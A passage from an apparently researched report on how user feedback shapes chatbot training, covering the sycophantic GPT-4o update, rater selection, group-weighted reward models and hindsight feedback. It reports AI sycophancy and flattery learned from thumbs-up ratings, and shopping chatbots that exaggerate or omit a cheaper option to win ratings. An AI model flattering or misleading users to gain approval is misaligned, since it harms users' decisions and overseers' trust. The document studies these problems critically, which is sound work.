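Chatbot logs contain nothing from users after they quit, so researchers can't tell from the logs whether someone hated the chatbot, moved to a rival or finished their project. Recruited panels have dropouts too, but their organisers know who left and can ask them why.

The analysis can remove even more of them. Hicke and Tomlinson needed at least one active day in each quarter of a person's history, so they excluded people active on fewer than four days from this part of the study. Most chatbot users are active on only a few days, and the excluded group would include people who tried Copilot once and disliked it. On Arena, only 6% of the voters in Chen and colleagues' data appeared over a month or more, though some of the others may have returned with a new network address. The finding that the same people became harsher therefore comes from an unusually persistent minority.

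Counting conversations instead of people makes the skew worse. If 90 people use a chatbot once a month and 10 people use it 30 times a month, those 10 account for 77% of the conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided this by sampling people according to how many days they were active and averaging across each person's days before comparing groups.

A company can recover some of the missing information by following everyone who started in a given week, including those who left the next day, and reporting what share still use the product three months later. It can also survey a random sample of those who stopped, though many won't reply.

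### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how a company can misread its own records. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

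Before release, the company's automated tests generally looked good, as did the small user test described earlier. None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early use and feedback had led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

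OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to take expert testers' impressions more seriously. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to try some versions with volunteers first. Volunteers may spot problems that automated tests miss, but people who sign up to test a chatbot are another self-selected group, so their approval would be weak evidence of what other users think.

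The release decision is good evidence that short-term approval misled a developer. OpenAI says it was wrong to trust positive results from users over a warning from its testers. The evidence that thumbs-up clicks caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI called this likely, but it made several changes at once and has not published a comparison of the model with and without the new reward. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI also failed to test for sycophancy, and such a test might have revealed the problem whatever its cause.

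We also don't know whether users' approval would have faded, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. An average can also rise while a few people have a terrible experience. If 99% of conversations become one point better and 1% become 50 points worse, the average still rises by about half a point. Flattery that is harmless in a conversation about a birthday poem may be harmful in one about stopping medication.

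### A controlled check on approval

Naveed and Fain avoided one of these difficulties by changing only the instructions given to a single model. In discussions of policy questions, people rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. A developer choosing between the two by user ratings would have picked the ordinary version, which gave in more easily to false claims in a separate test.

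The accuracy-first version had no obvious benefit that participants overlooked. In the email task, people's writing improved by similar amounts with every version. After the policy discussions, people were less confident in their opinion 13.9% of the time with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. Lower confidence is an improvement only if they had been too confident before.

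The experiment supports only part of the usual explanation of the GPT-4o episode. Making a model less agreeable lowered its ratings, but making it more agreeable than usual did not clearly raise them. The policy discussions had only about 50 people per version, so the study could have missed a modest increase that a company with millions of users would detect. The instructions also changed the model's tone, which people may have disliked more than the disagreement itself. Testing a version that disagrees warmly would help separate the two effects.

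### How online product tests look for novelty

Companies have run randomised tests on websites for much longer than on chatbots, and they have learned that some measures can mislead. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some people very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. More use of a chatbot could likewise mean that people need longer to get an answer.

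A change can look better than it is because it is new, or worse because users dislike change. People who know where every button is will be slower after a redesign, even if the new layout is better. The simplest check is to analyse newcomers separately, as Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues (2009) suggest in *Controlled experiments on the web*. Newcomers never used the old version, so they have no habits to unlearn, and either version would be new to them. But they may differ from established users in other ways.

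Another check is to plot the effect day by day. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues warn that people often mistake chance variation in the first few days for a trend, because early estimates rest on little data. If a test starts with a gain of 5% and ends with 1%, the novelty may have worn off, or the first figure may have been high by chance.

In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two better methods from Google. In the first, one group uses the new version for weeks while another uses the old one, and then both get the same version. If the groups still behave differently, the earlier experience must have changed their habits. In the second, Google compares people who have had the new version throughout with people randomly assigned to it for just one day.

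The second method would suit a chatbot. Suppose that after eight weeks, people give a thumbs-up to 62% of the old version's answers. People who get the new version for a single day approve of 66% of its answers, and people who have used it for all eight weeks approve of 60%. The new version scores 4 points above the old one among new users but 2 points below it among experienced users, so experience has lowered its approval by 6 points. If the two groups' figures were swapped, people would have disliked the change at first and then come to prefer it.

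Google used these methods to study adverts on its search pages. People learned to ignore adverts in general after seeing poor ones, and clicked more after seeing good ones. A short test would miss this and make extra adverts look more profitable than they were. Based on the results, Google halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages.

These methods miss some of what people have learned, because those who delete their cookies look like newcomers. People who leave altogether drop out of the comparison. Testing a chatbot this way would require the developer to keep the old version running for weeks. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days because it judged the new one unsafe to leave in place. No company should prolong a harmful release to find out whether people tire of it.

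## Training experiments that change whose feedback is used, or when it is given

OpenAI could not show that thumbs-up clicks had made GPT-4o sycophantic, because it had changed several things at once. Researchers can answer this kind of question with a training experiment, in which they train copies of one model on different feedback and keep everything else the same. They can then see whether a difference between raters leads to a difference between the trained models, which surveys and ratings alone can't show. Most of the experiments below use DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of responses.

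### Choosing raters by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the assembly resemble the public. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to the raters in PRISM. They had 57,750 pairs of responses rated by 1,394 people, and worked in three steps.

1. **Quotas.** They set targets for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, using US census estimates and, for religion, a Pew survey. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a group that makes up 20% of US adults had to fill 18–22% of the seats. The quotas covered one attribute at a time. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of pensioners but no female pensioners.
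2. **Lottery.** The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 raters. Many different sets of 145 people would do, and an algorithm gave each set a probability of winning. It made the chance of the rater least likely to be picked as high as possible, then did the same for the next least likely, and so on.
3. **Training.** In the "hard panel" version, they drew one panel and trained only on its 5,737 pairs. In the "soft panel" version, they kept everyone's pairs but weighted each rater by their chance of selection. Both versions averaged each rater's pairs first, so that people who had rated more did not count for more.

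The two versions are closely related. Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which is lower when the model favours the responses that raters preferred. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on rater i's pairs, πᵢ that rater's chance of selection, and k the panel size. A panel's loss is the average of its members' losses. Across all the panels the lottery could draw, rater i appears with probability πᵢ, so

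expected panel loss = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / k

Every panel has k members, so the raters' chances of selection add up to k, and the right-hand side equals the weighted average that the soft panel uses. Suppose there are three raters, A, B and C, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. Panels have two seats, and a quota requires a pensioner, which only C is. The possible panels are A with C and B with C, each with a 50% chance, so their average loss is ¼L₁ + ¼L₂ + ½L₃. Weighting the raters' losses by their chances of selection (0.5, 0.5 and 1), then dividing the sum by 2, gives the same result.

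This proof covers the loss, not the finished model. A single panel may lean one way by chance, and a model trained on its feedback can learn that lean. The soft panel smooths out these chance leanings, though unequal weights reduce its effective sample size.

### How much the lottery changed

Sana and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained some models on all the PRISM pairs without weights, and others on pairs from 230 raters in PRISM's representative US sample. They tested the models against a "constitution" of 75 principles, which about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project.

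OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did all the judging. It wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a different random order each time. At every model size, the hard panel's model ranked first, followed by those of the US sample, the soft panel and the full pool, and then the untrained model.

| Comparison between 8-billion-parameter models | Wins for the first model | 95% confidence interval |
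|---|---|---|
| Soft panel against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
| Hard panel against US sample | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |

On Arena's scale, the soft panel would lead the full pool by about 14 points and the hard panel would lead it by about 84. The soft panel's advantage grew with model size, from 0.038 for the smallest model to 0.076 for the largest, measured by the average number of its four rivals that an answer beat.

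The soft panel gives the better evidence about representation, because it and the full-pool model learned from the same pairs for the same number of steps. But the soft panel both matched US proportions and stopped prolific raters from counting for more. A third version that weighted every rater equally, without quotas, would separate the two effects.

The hard panel's bigger win is hard to attribute to representation. The soft panel has the same loss on average, so we would expect it to do about as well, but it did much worse. Luck may be one reason, because the researchers drew only one panel. The confidence intervals don't account for this, since they reflect variation in the rankings but not in which panel was drawn.

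Repeated training on the same pairs could also explain some of the gain. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data trained on each pair more often (about 20 times for the hard panel, 12 for the US sample and twice for the other two). The final ranking follows the same order. Sana and colleagues retrained the first two models for fewer steps, and the order held, but the hard panel's model still trained on each pair about 12 times. A control panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas would show how much of the gain comes from using a small, much-repeated dataset.

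The panel's nationality is also hard to reconcile with the representation account. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and 27 were in the UK. British members would not share American opinions just because they matched US quotas for age and religion. Yet this panel's model matched the American principles better than the model trained on 230 raters from the US sample.

### Models trained on women's and men's ratings

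Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected new ratings and trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the US and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (how well the chatbot recognised the user's feelings). All the prompts were about gender. The responses came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes instructed, for example, to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy.

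Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If half of women called a response toxic, about 45% of men would. Conservatives rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly in their ratings of any of the five qualities, and the researchers did not train separate models for the two countries.

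Researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, and repeated each comparison with seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and about 5 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

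In all three comparisons, the group that had judged the original responses more harshly produced the model with the better score. Harsher raters may separate good responses from mediocre ones more sharply, which would explain this. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini and agreed 85% of the time with two experts who checked 50 responses. But the same result would also appear if GPT-4o-mini's scores matched White liberals' idea of emotional awareness more closely. Asking Black and conservative participants to rate the finished models would show whether training on their own group's ratings had benefited them.

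Using seven base models also makes the finding look more thoroughly replicated than it is, because all seven learned from the same people. The study's 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a different group of 138 might have produced a different gap.

### Who rated, and how the ratings were combined

Ali and colleagues also changed how they processed the ratings while keeping the raters the same. Several of these processing choices affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did.

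| What changed | Comparison | Difference in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Women against men | 3.5 |
| Rating scale | Five options against two | 4.4 |
| How ratings were combined | All ratings against the average rating | 1.3 |
| How ratings were combined | All ratings against the majority's rating | 8.4 |
| How ratings were combined | All ratings against unanimous ratings only | 20.3 |

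In each row, the first option produced the less toxic model. The training algorithm also affected toxicity. With the same ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 2.0.

The scale result comes from five-point ratings that Ali and colleagues converted into "agree" or "disagree", dropping the neutral ones. It shows that discarding detail and data hurts training, but nobody used a two-option form, and people given one might have answered differently.

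The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers should preserve it. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data, since people disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses and requiring unanimity would have discarded most of them. The comparison with averaging is more informative, because averaging gives each response a single label, as majority voting does, but did almost as well as keeping every rating. If two people call a response harmless and one calls it extremely toxic, the average is a middling score that still reflects the objection a majority vote would discard.

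### Do raters pass on unrelated opinions?

A narrower worry is that a model trained on Americans' taste in recipes or travel tips might also pick up American views on politics. In one small experiment, researchers tested this with PRISM raters from the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico. For each country, they trained a separate copy of a half-billion-parameter model on about 600 pairs, all from conversations that PRISM had not steered toward values or controversy. They then gave each copy questions from international opinion surveys.

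No copy reliably matched its own country better than the others. The US and UK copies matched their own country's opinions slightly better and the Chilean and Mexican copies did so slightly worse, but all four differences were compatible with zero.

The US and UK copies wrote a little differently. For example, the US copy used more colons and the UK copy used more question marks. But only 3 of 22 features of style differed reliably, and 22 independent tests would produce at least three such results about one time in ten even if the copies had the same style. A program that tried to tell the copies apart by style was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

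This is compatible with Ali and colleagues' results. They found that training changed the quality people had rated but had no significant effect on other qualities. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness. Together, the two experiments suggest that raters mostly influence the qualities they judge. But 600 pairs is very little data, and a larger model trained on millions of ratings might pick up more.

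### Training for the group that a model serves worst

A representative pool still has a majority, and a reward model trained on everyone mostly learns what the majority wants. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that for a group with distinctive preferences, the shortfall compared with a model trained just for that group is at least

constant × distinctiveness × (1 − the group's share of raters)

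They call this an impossibility result, but it shows only that one reward can't fully suit people who want different things. The size of the shortfall in practice depends on the constant and on people's real preferences.

Their alternative, max-min training, uses a separate reward model for each group. If the developer doesn't know which group each rater belongs to, an algorithm alternates between estimating each rater's group and refitting the reward models. Training then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the model for that group.

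Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and the developer can choose between three styles of answer.

| Style | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average over all users | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training picks A, which has the highest average. Max-min training picks B, because its worse-off group does better than the worse-off group under A or C.

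Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write film reviews. In their data, a majority wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced very positive reviews but did not account for the minority's preference for short ones.

Max-min training gives the worst-off group the same protection whether that group is 40% of users or 0.4%, so a tiny group with extreme tastes could make the model worse for everyone else. It also compares rewards between groups, but pairwise choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. Raters' choices therefore can't establish which group is worst off, and the developer has to decide how to align the groups' reward scales.

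### When the minority has too few ratings

A third difficulty is that max-min training learns a minority's reward model only from that minority's ratings, as Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) point out in *SharedRep-RLHF*. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, its reward model has 100 examples, and its random error will be about ten times as large as with all 10,000. Max-min training then optimises for a poor estimate of the minority's preferences.

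Their solution assumes that groups care about the same traits but in different proportions:

reward for a group = w₁ × trait 1 + w₂ × trait 2 + … 

The reward model learns the traits from everybody's ratings but learns the weights, w, separately for each group. If both groups value brevity, for example, the majority's many ratings help the model learn what counts as brief, and the model needs the minority's few ratings only to learn how much that group cares about it. The final step is still max-min training.

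Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems. The table gives the minority's average score for the finished models.

| Minority's share of raters | Film reviews: max-min → shared traits | Maths: max-min → shared traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 → 0.687 | 0.239 → 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 → 0.690 | 0.137 → 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 → 0.706 | 0.194 → 0.293 |
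| 15% | – | 0.317 → 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 → 0.725 | 0.296 → 0.270 |

Models trained with the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so both methods left a sizeable gap. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In the maths task, ordinary max-min training did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough ratings of its own.

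The maths results are also erratic. Max-min training did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, and the shared-traits method generally did worse as the minority grew, although more data from a group should help. The published margins of error, at most 0.004, are so small that they probably leave out variation between training runs. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the pattern is real.

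No people took part in these tests. The researchers divided the data at random and generated each group's choices from a formula. For maths, the majority's formula gave 80% of the weight to brevity and 20% to correctness, while the minority's gave 80% to detailed step-by-step reasoning and 20% to correctness. The formulas therefore gave both groups a shared preference for correctness. Real groups may have less in common, and the developer would first have to decide which groups to count.

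Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematical guarantee limits the error for every group, and the limit shrinks as the total number of ratings grows, whoever supplies them. This can't hold for a group that supplies no ratings, because nothing in the data would reveal its weights. Shared traits can reduce the number of ratings needed from a small group, but researchers still have to recruit some of its members.

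### Asking for ratings after the consequences

Changing the raters doesn't help if they all judge too early. A customer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot can say whether it was pleasant and seemed helpful, but doesn't yet know whether the television it recommended has the right features. The rating therefore depends partly on the customer's prediction about the television, which the chatbot can make more favorable by exaggerating.

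Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy in which raters learn what happened before they judge. They call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main task, a shop offers three products, and only the chatbot can see their full specifications. The customer has one essential requirement, asks questions, and then buys a product or leaves. The researchers scored the outcome as follows:

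- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Two models have it, priced at $1,438 and $1,860. A third costs $1,010, but its specifications don't list its resolution. Buying the cheaper 8K model scores 1, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77, and buying the third scores −1.

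A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers and supplied all the ratings used in training. In each comparison, it talked to two shops' chatbots and chose between their services. It chose straight after the conversations in the immediate version, while in the hindsight version it was first shown whether its purchase met the requirement. That information came from the simulated world rather than the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot could not get a better rating by promising a better outcome.

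Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on immediate feedback and measured satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. Satisfaction reached 0.97, but the outcome score was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the model's simulated customers bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the outcome score to 0.18. When the small model itself simulated the consequences, the outcome score was 0.12, so the method did not depend on a much stronger simulator.

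### The test with people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people recruited through Prolific, with half assigned to each version. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, read replies the chatbot had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy a product. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

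| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most useful for developers. The 0.05-point gap in immediate ratings is well within chance for groups of this size, so a company that collected only those ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good, even though one of them left most buyers wanting their money back.

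The human participants tested the chatbots but did not train them. To check the simulated raters, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. Ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how many people disagreed. The experiment shows that hindsight can improve simulated feedback. The same is likely true of feedback from real customers, but this has not been established.

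With partial hindsight, a chatbot can also earn a good rating while leaving out a better option. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain. Showing raters the full details of every product would expose the omission, and the researchers tried this with the Llama 2 model, but outside a simulation people rarely learn about the better option they missed.

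Training on hindsight feedback also helped somewhat outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original Llama 3 model was right 44% of the time, the version trained on immediate feedback 43% and the hindsight version 50%. But shopping is an unusually easy case, because a product either has a feature or lacks it, and the buyer soon finds out. The results of a chatbot's advice about a career or a marriage may take years to appear, and a simulator would have to guess them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such long chains of events would need a more elaborate method.

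### What remains untested on frontier models

The largest model trained in these experiments had 14 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is almost 30 times as large. Frontier developers also combine human ratings with other kinds of training, which could reduce the effect of a bias in the ratings, while heavier optimisation could increase it. The soft panel's advantage grew between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which hints that the choice of raters matters more for larger models, but three model sizes are too few to extend the trend to a frontier model.

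Recruiting new raters also can't widen the narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found, because all the methods for changing whose feedback counts use responses that a model has already written. A frontier developer would have to vary the responses as well as the raters.

None of these experiments trained models on ratings from the same people at different stages of use. Hindsight feedback corrects for consequences that a rater hasn't seen yet, which is a different problem from enthusiasm that wears off. A company with a popular chatbot could test for fading enthusiasm with ratings it already has. Using ratings from people who stayed for at least three months, it could train one copy of a model on those from their first week and another on the same number from their third month. New users could then compare the two without knowing which is which.
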